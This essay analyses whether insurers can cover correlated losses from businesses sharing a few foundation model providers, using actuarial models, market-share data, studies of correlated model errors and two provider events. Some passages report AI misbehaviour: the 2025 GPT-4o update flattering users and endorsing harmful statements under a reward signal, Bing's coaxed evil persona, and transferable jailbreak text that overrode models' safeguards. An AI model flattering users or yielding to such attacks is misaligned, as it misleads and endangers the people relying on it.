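# Insurability of correlated catastrophic losses from shared foundation models

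## What makes a loss insurable, and what a shared cause does to a pool

Insurance is a contract in which a company takes a fixed payment now and promises to pay for a specified loss if it happens later. Private insurers cover fires, car crashes, lawsuits and data breaches, but not every danger. A risk is insurable when an insurer can cover it, stay solvent and charge a price that buyers will accept. Floods, wars, earthquakes and epidemics have traditionally been hard to insure because they strike many customers at once. Commercial artificial intelligence may be adding another risk of this kind.

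The reason lies in how businesses obtain AI. Most of them rent access to a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many different products and services. The company that makes the model and sells access to it is the provider. A business that uses an AI system in its own work or products is a deployer, and often a software firm sits between the two. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the software firm Harvey as an example of such a middleman and the law firm Orrick as an example of a deployer. Citing figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, they put the share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at over 80% of the market in which companies buy access to models. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a stake in the subject.)

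A provider event is a single fault, change, outage or withdrawal at a provider that affects everyone who relies on its model. Insurance works best when losses arrive one at a time, but a provider event could cause losses in the same week at a bank, a hospital and a law firm that have never dealt with one another. It can reach a great many of a provider's customers, though not necessarily all of them. Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider.

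### How an insurer pools risk

Pooling depends on an insurer being able to predict fairly closely how many of its customers will have a loss this year, even though it cannot know which ones. It can do this if it has enough customers and their losses are independent.

An insurance premium starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A business with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. An insurer that charged exactly $10,000 would break even on average but eventually go bankrupt, because a run of bad years would use up its money. Insurers therefore add a margin to the premium and hold extra money in reserve.

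Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, writes these needs down as two conditions. The paper concerns capped software subscriptions, which Gomes analyzes as if they were insurance policies, but the conditions are the usual actuarial ones:

- Total premiums must come to at least (1 + η) times the expected total loss, where η is the safety margin.
- The insurer must hold a further sum R, large enough that the probability of losses above premiums plus R stays below a small tolerance α.

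Insurers hold R as capital to absorb unexpected losses, separate from the reserves they set aside for claims they already expect to pay. The law partly determines how much capital they need. Rules such as the European Union's Solvency II, as Trout and colleagues summarize them, typically require enough to survive a 1-in-200 loss, which is the annual loss that the insurer has a 0.5% probability of exceeding.

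The investors who supply an insurer's capital could earn a return elsewhere, and they want to be paid for the chance of losing their money. That payment comes out of premiums. Two risks with the same expected loss can therefore have very different prices, and the one with larger losses in bad years costs more to insure.

An insurer has two further ways to limit its losses in a bad year. One is the policy limit, the most it will pay under one policy. A thousand policies with a limit of $1 million each cannot cost it more than $1 billion in total. If losses are independent, this ceiling hardly matters because the insurer will never come near it.

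The other tool is reinsurance, in which an insurer (the cedent) passes risk to another company (the reinsurer). In a proportional treaty, the two share premiums and losses in a fixed ratio. In an excess-of-loss treaty, the cedent bears losses up to a set amount, say $20 million a year, and the reinsurer pays losses above it. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser describe two services that reinsurance performs. It lets an insurer shed risk that is too concentrated, and it moves risks that are large for a whole society to whoever can best bear them. An insurer with too many houses on one stretch of coast needs the first service. A reinsurer can hold that coastal risk alongside others around the world, such as earthquakes in Japan and hailstorms in Germany, which do not happen together.

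All of this assumes that the insurer knows what it has covered, and with a new technology it may not. Affirmative coverage is cover that a policy expressly grants for a named risk. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Silent coverage is possible cover under a policy that neither names nor excludes the risk. For example, if a lawyer files a brief full of court cases that a chatbot invented and the client sues, the insurer may have to pay even if the lawyer's professional liability policy doesn't mention AI.

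*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines silent AI exposure as an AI-related loss that falls under a policy whose drafters did not clearly consider AI. The term follows "silent cyber," insurers' name for computer-related losses that turned up under ordinary property policies. Leung and colleagues think the AI version is harder to sort out, because the parties to a claim may dispute whether the AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was only part of the background.

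Silent coverage also hides accumulation risk, the risk that one cause will produce claims on many policies that look separate. An insurer may hold AI exposure in its cyber, professional liability and company directors' policies, with different staff in charge of each, and nobody adds up the total. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. The figure is rough, but there is little doubt that most of the exposure is silent.

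### The insurability criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner published the nine criteria usually used to decide whether private insurers can take on a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, arranges them in three groups.

Five of the criteria are actuarial. Losses should occur at random. The insurer should be able to pay the maximum possible loss, and to estimate and afford the average loss. Losses should be frequent enough for the insurer to estimate their rate, and the buyer should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two more criteria concern the market. The premium should cover the insurer's costs and still be affordable for customers, and policy limits should be high enough to be useful to them. The last two are societal. Cover must fit with public policy, and it must be legal.

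The nine criteria overlap. *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability*, which applied the same list to a very different risk, describes them as "not all independent of one another." Leung and colleagues count eight criteria and condense them into six for AI.

| Criterion | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss is accidental, and neither side can choose when it happens |
| Assessable probability and size | Data or models good enough to support a price |
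| Independence | One policyholder's loss does not make another's more likely |
| Bounded maximum loss | A worst case that the insurer's capital and reinsurance can meet |
| Affordable premium | A price that pays for losses and capital, and that customers will accept |
| No intentional act | The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose or stop taking care |

Leung and colleagues list independence as a separate condition, which neither version of Berliner's own list does, because they expect a failed foundation model to break it. They also drop part of Berliner's concern with unequal knowledge. The last row of the table covers moral hazard, the tendency of people with cover to take less care, but no row covers adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. Adverse selection may well matter here. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate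 insurance in six countries and found stronger demand among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures.

Losses can be random without being independent. If a thousand people bet on the same outcome of a single coin toss, the result is random and the odds are known, but everyone wins or loses together. An insurer that covered all thousand bets would gain nothing from pooling them, because its risk would be the same as on one very large bet.

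Trout and colleagues treat insurability as a spectrum that depends in part on an insurer's appetite, and Jia and colleagues call their own scoring inherently subjective, so the criteria don't give a yes-or-no answer. Price matters too. A risk that meets the criteria poorly can become insurable if the buyer will pay enough, while one that meets them well goes uninsured if the buyer won't pay the insurer's minimum price. The criteria are more useful for identifying what makes a risk hard to insure than for deciding whether it is insurable. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) used them this way. It applied Berliner's criteria one by one to 994 cyber losses from a database of companies' operational losses, and found that the obstacles were highly interrelated losses, a lack of data and severe gaps between what buyers and insurers knew.

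### The floor under the average loss

Why independence matters so much is a question with an exact answer. Let an insurer hold N policies. Each has a yearly loss with variance σ², the usual measure of how far outcomes scatter around their mean; its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on any two policies: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

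σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

The formula above comes from writing the variance of the total loss as a sum of N² terms, one for each ordered pair of policies. N of these terms pair a policy with itself, and each contributes σ². The other N(N − 1) pair two different policies, and each contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the average loss.

If ρ is zero, only σ²/N remains, and it approaches zero as the insurer adds policies. The standard deviation of the average loss falls with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many policies cut it to a tenth. This reduction is the economic case for being a large insurer. Gomes derives the same rule for subscriptions.

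If ρ is above zero, it helps to rearrange the terms:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second part contains N. It shrinks toward zero as the insurer adds policies but is never negative, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ². Averaging cancels the part of each loss that comes from the policyholder's own luck, because one firm's good year offsets another's bad one, but it cannot cancel the part that is the same for everybody.

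The floor has another reading that I think underwriters would find more alarming than the algebra.

The average loss across 1/ρ independent policies has a variance of ρσ². With a correlation of only 0.05, a pool of any size is no steadier than one of 20 independent policies.

### A thousand deployers

Take an insurer with 1,000 deployers as customers, each with a policy that pays $1 million if its AI system causes a serious loss.

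In case A the losses are independent, and each deployer has a 1% chance of one in a given year. The insurer expects 10 losses, or $10 million. The variance of the number of losses is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.1 losses, or roughly $3 million. The 1-in-200 loss is $19 million, and the 1-in-1,000 loss is $21 million, only about twice the expected loss.

In case B, the deployers all rely on one foundation model. Each has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own. There is also a 0.2% yearly chance of a provider event, which would hit each deployer with probability one half. A deployer can claim only once. The insurer expects 9 losses in an ordinary year and 504.5 in a year with the provider event. The average weighted by probability is 0.998 × 9 + 0.002 × 504.5, or just under 10 losses, so the expected loss is still about $10 million.

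The provider event accounts for a tenth of the expected loss but 98% of the variance. In squared millions of dollars, ordinary scatter within each kind of year contributes about 9.4 to the variance, and the gap between years with and without the event contributes 0.998 × 0.002 × 495.5², or about 490. The total is about 499, which gives a standard deviation of about $22 million.

The general formula gives the same result. In case A, growth from 1,000 policies to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation of the average loss per policy from about $3,150 to $315. In case B, the same growth reduces it only from about $22,300 to $22,100, and further growth would barely lower it, even though the correlation between any two deployers is just 0.05 or so. The total loss from one provider event, however, grows from $500 million to $50 billion. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that when the tail of the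 distribution (the rare, very large losses) is very heavy, each new policy can add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to pay for one.

The standard deviation does not fully describe a pool's risk either, as a third case shows. In case C, the shared event is milder and much more common. It has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and when it does, each deployer has a 10% chance of a loss. Each deployer's own chance of a loss is 0.5%. The expected loss and standard deviation are almost the same as in case B, but the bad years are very different.

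| | Case A: independent losses | Case B: rare, severe shared event | Case C: common, milder shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| 1-in-200 loss | $19 million | $18 million | $117 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1 in 200 years | $20 million | $213 million | $122 million |
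| 1-in-1,000 loss | $21 million | about $500 million | $125 million |

Case C is expensive but manageable. The shared event happens about once in twenty years, often enough for the insurer to learn what it costs, and the worst year is not much worse than a bad one. In Case B, the worst year is much worse than a bad one, and an insurer that kept careful records for ten years would have a 98% chance of never seeing the provider event. Its data would then look like those of an independent pool, with average losses of $9 million a year, and its actuaries could reasonably conclude that they had been overcharging. For AI, even ten years of records do not exist. Gomes sees no loss history from which to estimate how AI catastrophes cluster, and suggests using data from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases.

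A shared cause also makes the affordable-premium criterion harder to meet. Suppose the insurer wants to survive a 1-in-1,000 year, and its investors ask for 8% a year on the capital they put at risk. The insurer needs about $11 million beyond the expected loss in case A and about $490 million in case B. The return on that capital adds about $880 to each premium in case A and about $39,000 in case B, although the customer's expected loss is $10,000 in both.

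Lower policy limits reduce these sums without changing their proportions. If the insurer cut its limit to $100,000, the provider event would cost $50 million instead of $500 million, but the expected annual loss would also drop to $1 million, so the event would still equal about fifty years of expected losses. Customers would also have a tenth of the protection.

Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer's other business isn't exposed to the same cause of loss. Suppose ten such insurers each buy cover from the same reinsurer for annual losses above $20 million. If losses are independent, any one insurer exceeds $20 million about once in 670 years, usually by $1–2 million. If all ten thousand deployers rely on one model and it fails, all ten insurers exceed that threshold in the same year, and the reinsurer owes about $4.8 billion. Reinsurers can diversify windstorm risk by covering different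 parts of the world, but this does little when businesses on every continent use the same product.

### Why a 1-in-200 standard can miss the event

In the table, case B has a slightly lower 1-in-200 loss than case A, even though only case B includes a half-billion-dollar disaster. An insurer that set its capital strictly by that measure would hold less against the more dangerous pool.

The 1-in-200 loss is the loss that only 0.5% of years exceed. In case B the provider event happens in 0.2% of years, all of which exceed it. The other 0.3% are years without the event in which unusually many deployers happen to have losses of their own, and these years determine the 1-in-200 loss. Losses in those years are slightly lower than in case A, because each deployer's own chance of a loss is 0.9% rather than 1%. The size of the provider event doesn't affect the 1-in-200 loss, which would still be $18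 million if the event cost ten times as much.

The 1-in-200 loss jumps when the yearly chance of the provider event passes 0.5%. If that chance rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and each deployer's own chance falls to 0.7% so that the expected loss stays at about $10 million, the 1-in-200 loss rises from $18 million to nearly $490 million. Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of a severe fault at an AI provider closely enough to tell 0.2% from 0.6%, so the capital requirement could differ by a factor of more than twenty depending on a guess.

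Insurers faced a version of this problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *World Insurance Report*'s "The limits of insurability" recounts that the Geneva Association then warned that the industry had to consider the possible maximum loss as well as the probable maximum loss, because risk does not stop at a cut-off that is often arbitrary.

One remedy is to measure the average loss in the worst 1 in 200 years, which actuaries call tail value at risk. This measure includes losses beyond the mark and clearly separates the cases, at $20 million in case A and $213 million in case B. Gomes prefers it where tails are heavy, and also suggests a tolerance of 0.1% instead of the conventional 1% for catastrophic exposures. Both the measure and the stricter tolerance still require a probability for the event. Insurers can avoid that requirement with a stress scenario, in which they assume the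 event has happened and estimate what they would owe. Property insurers have long used hurricane and earthquake models for this purpose, and Trout and colleagues urge modeling firms and regulators to build the equivalent for AI.

Regulators apply the standard to an insurer's whole business, not to one line. A group with $20 billion of capital could pay $500 million and stay solvent, so case B would bankrupt only a specialist insurer. But the group would owe all its capital if it had about 40,000 such policies tied to the same model, and with silent coverage it might not know how many it had. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly as businesses grow dependent on a few providers.

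Case B is as bad as it is largely because it assumes that all 1,000 deployers share one model. If half of them moved to a second provider with an independent 0.2% chance of an event, the expected loss would not change, but the standard deviation would fall from $22 million to $16 million and the 1-in-1,000 loss would drop from about $500 million to roughly $265 million. Most of that improvement would disappear if the two providers' models tended to fail at the same time and on the same tasks.

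## Whether different AI models fail together

The protection an insurer gets from a second provider depends on how many businesses already rely on the same few companies and how much those companies' models actually differ.

### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues report that the three largest providers account for over 80% of deployments, a figure from Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveys corporate buyers of AI. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* puts 2025 enterprise usage at about 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, or 88% in total, with Meta at 8%. A few months earlier, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the three leaders' combined share at 77%.

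The combined share is more trustworthy than the ranking. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, which ranks first in its surveys. Its mid-year survey covered only 150 technical decision-makers, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025), while its annual one covered 500 US executives. OpenAI is well ahead, with about 56% of spending, in a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. But the same three companies lead in both firms' surveys.

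A provider's share of usage can differ from its share of deployments. One bank that sends a model a billion requests can outweigh a thousand small firms in a usage survey, while an insurer may have policies with all thousand. The mid-year figures also cover only larger US companies and financially successful AI start-ups, and leave out consumer products, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Estimates of the market's size vary too. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds a fortyfold range among four widely cited figures for 2025. Later in the same report, Trout and colleagues list the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks. Their 80% figure is a fair guess based on surveys that are now a year old, not a count of businesses.

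Menlo Ventures estimates that more than half of companies' AI spending in 2025 went to finished applications. A business that buys an application may not know which model it runs on, and its insurer may not know either.

The chance that two of an insurer's customers use the same provider matters more to the insurer than the three leaders' combined share. That chance is the sum of the squared shares, which with the 2025 figures is 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² + 0.08², or about 28%. If each deployer uses a single provider, in these proportions, and the losses of any two deployers have a correlation of 0.05 when they share a provider and zero when they don't, the average correlation across the pool is about 0.014. The average loss per policy in a very large pool is then about as steady as in a pool of 70 independent policies. If every deployer used the same provider, it would be only as steady as in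 a pool of 20.

If customers of different providers also have slightly correlated losses, at 0.02, the average correlation doubles to about 0.029 and the effective number of independent risks falls from 70 to 35. A single provider would give 20, so the correlation between providers removes more than two-thirds of the benefit of having several, even with market shares unchanged.

### How one cause reaches many businesses

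Trout and colleagues sort the sources of accumulation risk into three types. A single point of failure is one company or product that many others depend on. Correlation, as they use the term, means that the same outside trigger harms deployments that are otherwise independent. Systemic risk comes from interactions among AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little or no human oversight. The first three columns below follow their account.

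| Source | Type | How it reaches many deployers | Would a second model provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model provider | Single point of failure | A flaw, update or withdrawal affects applications that run on its models | Yes, if the deployer notices and can switch |
| Cloud company | Single point of failure | An outage takes down the computers that run many AI systems | Only if it uses a different cloud |
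| Application developer or tool | Single point of failure | A bug in one popular product affects all its customers | Usually not |
| Weakness common to the technology | Correlation | One attack works on many models, or on a protocol they all use | Only if its models resist the attack |
| Change in the law | Correlation | One ruling or statute makes many businesses liable | No |
| Interactions among agents | Systemic | Agents react to one another and amplify a mistake | Unclear |

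Cloud computing is nearly as concentrated as the market for models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on, so a deployer that uses two model providers may still depend on the same data centers for both.

Changes in the law are the least technical source of correlated losses on the list and have the clearest precedent. Trout and colleagues recall that the US market for business liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways insurers had not predicted. An appeals court ruling that expanded AI deployers' liability could have a similar effect, regardless of whose models they had bought.

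A new model with stronger hacking abilities can also raise the risk for businesses that have never used it, even if nothing malfunctions. Trout and colleagues cite Claude Mythos, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as a release that changed the risks through its capabilities alone.

The evidence on interactions among agents is mostly anecdotal so far. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out in later conversations, an effect nobody had designed. Trout and colleagues report no catastrophic loss from such effects, and they expect no more than fifty people worldwide study them full-time.

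Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration from correlation in *The AI resilience challenge*, published on November 23, 2026. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), concentration arises when organizations rely on a common provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation arises when systems with no common provider fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Correlation is harder to see because the systems may keep running while making the same bad decisions. The pattern may appear only later, in complaints, lawsuits or insurance claims at unconnected organizations.

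The report places AI risks in four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to explain, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance

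A well-documented outage at a large provider would belong in the second zone, and correlated bad decisions would probably belong in the third or fourth. The researchers say a risk can move between zones as adoption and controls change.

All of this is reasoned opinion. The evidence consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Brokers have issued similar warnings. Visavadia's *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (2026) reports Aon's concern about failures at major technology companies, and Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper arguing that flaws in widely used models could cause correlated losses across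 industries and countries. The available measurements come from computer science.

### Experiments on shared errors

Researchers were studying this problem, which they called algorithmic monoculture, before most businesses used language models. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them by its own imperfect judgment or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, but together they can end up with worse hires than if both had used their own judgment. This is because the firm that picks second would gain more from an independent ranking than from the remaining candidates on a list its rival has already used. The result doesn't require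 a sudden failure, since it can arise when both firms make the same small mistakes.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every decision-maker's system fails the same person, and divided that by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If all three actually reject 1%, the ratio is 10. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how each deployer adapted the model to its task. So deployers of the same model won't necessarily make the same mistakes, and systems from different companies may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data.

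The largest direct test on language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That leaderboard's questions have four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

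Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The second result is more worrying for insurers because businesses are most likely to buy the larger, more accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two such models that each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 90.5% of them. After correcting for this, the researchers still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge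 gave higher scores to models that resembled it, which is a problem for businesses that use one AI system to check another.

One reason to expect this convergence is that developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Another is that models stop making careless mistakes as they improve, so their remaining errors are on questions that are hard for all of them.

Some of the measured similarity may come from flaws in the tests, though. The leaderboard with the 60% result uses a general knowledge test called MMLU, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing a mistake. For a model that scores 90%, such questions could make up a large part of its apparent errors. The models in these studies are also old, and answering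 multiple-choice questions is very different from handling a company's payments.

Joint failures can also become rarer even as the correlation between models' failures rises. If two models each fail on a share p of tasks, and their failures have a correlation of r, both fail on a share p² + rp(1 − p). Two weak models that each fail on 20% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 8.8% of tasks. Two better models that each fail on 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both fail on only 3.1%. The better pair is safer overall, but its second model adds less protection, because it fails 62% of the time when the first one does, compared with 44% for the weaker pair.

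Attacks can also cross from one company's models to another's. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed text that overrode the safeguards of small, openly available models and then tried it on commercial ones. It worked in about two-thirds of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now obsolete, but the results show that a weakness found in some models can spread to other providers' models without affecting them all equally.

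Trout and colleagues list newer examples, including malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent and training-data tampering that could affect several developers. So far, researchers have only demonstrated attacks this broad, and none has lasted or caused a major loss.

### What a second provider is worth

Diversifying across providers protects an insurer less when the providers' failures overlap. Suppose the earlier pool of 1,000 deployers is split evenly between two providers, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of an event. If the events are independent, both providers have one in the same year about once in 250,000 years. If one in ten of each provider's events also strikes the other, this happens about once in 5,000 years. If half do, it happens about once in 1,000 years, and the insurer owes about $500 million, the same as if it had never diversified.

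The standard deviation rises only from $16 million with independent events to $19 million if half of them are shared. Diversification across providers still reduces losses in ordinary bad years, but even a small overlap brings back much of the extreme loss that diversification was supposed to remove.

Several features of the market reduce correlation. One is that each provider has different families of models. This protects against a bad update to one family, but not against a problem with the provider's data centers or legal position, which can affect all its models at once.

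Keeping a second provider on standby is the most direct remedy. Trout and colleagues claim that most application developers do this, but they cite no source, and the survey evidence supports only a weaker claim. a16z reports that 78% of large companies use OpenAI's models in production and 44% use Anthropic's, which would mean at least 22% use both. Some of these companies may use one for writing software and the other for customer service, with no plan for either to replace the other.

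A standby also works only when the deployer knows that something is wrong. An outage is obvious, and software can redirect requests within seconds. If a model starts giving slightly worse medical summaries, nothing triggers the switch. Thousands of deployers switching at once could also overload the standby provider. Trout and colleagues want common protocols that would spread the demand, because today's arrangements mostly manage each company's own load. They add that foundation model providers don't yet have the big cloud companies' record of reliability.

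Fast patching limits how long a fault can do damage, which Trout and colleagues call an underappreciated benefit. Asbestos claims built up for decades before insurers understood what they had covered, whereas AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to cause harm. But each quick change to a widely used model is another chance to introduce a fault.

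The variety of uses may be the strongest protection. An arithmetic error could be expensive for an accountant but harmless to an advertising agency. The $500 million loss is for a provider event that harms half of all deployers. If the fault matters in only 5% of uses, the same pool loses about $59 million that year, including its ordinary losses. But an insurer that specializes in one profession loses most of this protection, because its customers use their models for the same work.

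### When shared errors become shared claims

The experiments measure whether two models err on the same question. The correlation between those errors can differ widely from an insurer's ρ, the correlation that limits pooling, which concerns whether two policyholders lose money in the same year.

Losses among users of the same model can be close to independent if the model's error rate is stable and known, and insurers could then pool them in the ordinary way. For example, two law firms might use a model that invents a court case in one brief in every thousand. On the same test, the firms' copies of the model would make nearly the same errors. But the firms write different briefs, so an insurer could learn almost nothing about one firm's losses from whether the other had a bad year.

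Losses become correlated when the error rate is uncertain or changes for everyone. Suppose the yearly chance of a loss at each of 1,000 deployers is either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal probability, depending on how good this year's models turn out to be. The expected number of losses is still 10, as it would be with a fixed 1% chance, but the standard deviation rises from about 3.1 losses to 5.9. In a poor year the insurer has around 15 losses, which is more than expected but still quite insurable.

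For shared model errors to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a loss must rise sharply at many businesses at once. This might happen if an update introduced a fault, or if everyone's model were used in the same unfamiliar situation on the same day. The errors must then get past human checks and cause damage that somebody can claim for. Each of these steps reduces the number of claims, but no one has measured by how much.

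Court rulings can also connect losses that began separately. Suppose that hiring software from several companies, running on different models, has rejected qualified older applicants for three years, and the employers have faced only a few unrelated complaints. If a court then rules that employers are liable for this kind of error, all of them could face claims within months, including for decisions made years before. A standby contract would not have helped, because every model worked as usual, and a patch made after the decisions would not have helped either.

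Slow shared errors like these are hard to detect, but they may give insurers time to change prices or policy wording at renewal. Insurers have no time to react to a sudden change, which a provider can cause by updating or withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use.

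## Two events at AI providers: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and the model withdrawal of June 2026

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, the model behind ChatGPT suddenly began flattering its users. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to abruptly switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. Ordinary outages are more common. None of these events led to a catastrophic insured loss, but they are documented in enough detail to work out what an insurer would have owed.

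### The policies a claim could fall under

An event at an AI provider can cost a deployer money directly, for example through lost sales, or lead a client to sue the deployer. Different policies cover these losses, and each has a trigger, meaning what must happen before the insurer owes anything.

| Cover | What the insurer pays | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption, in a property policy | Profit lost while the business cannot operate normally | Physical loss or damage |
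| Civil authority, in a property policy | Profit lost because a government order closes the business | An order that follows physical damage, usually nearby |
| Contingent business interruption, often in a cyber policy | Profit lost because a supplier's systems are down | A failure at the supplier that outlasts a waiting period |
| Professional liability | Damages owed to clients, and legal costs | A client's claim that the work was negligent |

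Ordinary business interruption cover is of little use here. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson points out that courts have consistently required damage to tangible property, and a model that is unavailable or gives wrong answers does not damage the deployer's buildings or computers.

Contingent business interruption cover fits better, but it is limited. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, it often has waiting periods of eight hours or more and sublimits, which are caps below the main policy limit. With the simplest kind of waiting period, the insurer pays only for the hours after the period ends.

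Cyber policies also pay for hacking and data theft, but losses from a model's bad answers are harder to fit into them. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns policyholders that an insurer may accept claims for cyber incidents but refuse those for model failures, hallucinations or poor business output.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described the cause of the flattery in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited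 flattery.

The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A business that used ChatGPT would therefore have had no warning to check the model's work more carefully.

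OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, and OpenAI had reduced its effects after three.

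The update's reach is less certain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, but that figure counts everyone who used the chatbot, not only those who talked to the faulty version. OpenAI's account also covers only ChatGPT, not the versions of GPT-4o that other companies had built into their products. Most of the documented exposure was among individuals, some of whom were using ChatGPT at work.

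No form of business interruption cover would have applied, because nothing stopped working. A professional liability claim is easier to imagine. Suppose that on the Saturday a financial adviser asked ChatGPT to check a plan to put a retired client's savings into one company's shares, and ChatGPT praised it. If the client lost money and sued, the adviser's insurer might well have had to pay, even if the policy did not mention AI. The dispute would have been about whether the adviser was careless, so the client would not have had to prove anything about the update.

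The insurer would have had much more trouble recognizing the claim as part of a provider event. If the update raised the number of seriously bad answers from 10 to 15 in every 10,000, two-thirds of the bad answers given that weekend would have occurred anyway, and nobody could tell which third the update had caused. An insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, but it usually has to show that the fault more likely than not caused the loss. Here the chance is only one in three, so the insurer would fail without other evidence. It could succeed on the rates alone only if the update had more than doubled the rate of bad answers.

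The same problem could affect reinsurance. Some excess-of-loss treaties cover the losses from a single event instead of a whole year's losses, and the cedent must then show that its claims have a common cause. A cedent with 200 claims from careless advisers, arriving over two or three years, might be unable to show this and so be unable to collect on the cover it had bought for an accumulation of losses.

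No insured loss from the update has come to light. The update exposed a great many people to the same fault within two days, but it probably didn't increase costly mistakes at work enough to cause a wave of claims. Flattery is also easier to notice than a slight drop in accuracy, and a fault of that kind might have lasted for months.

### Outages and the waiting period

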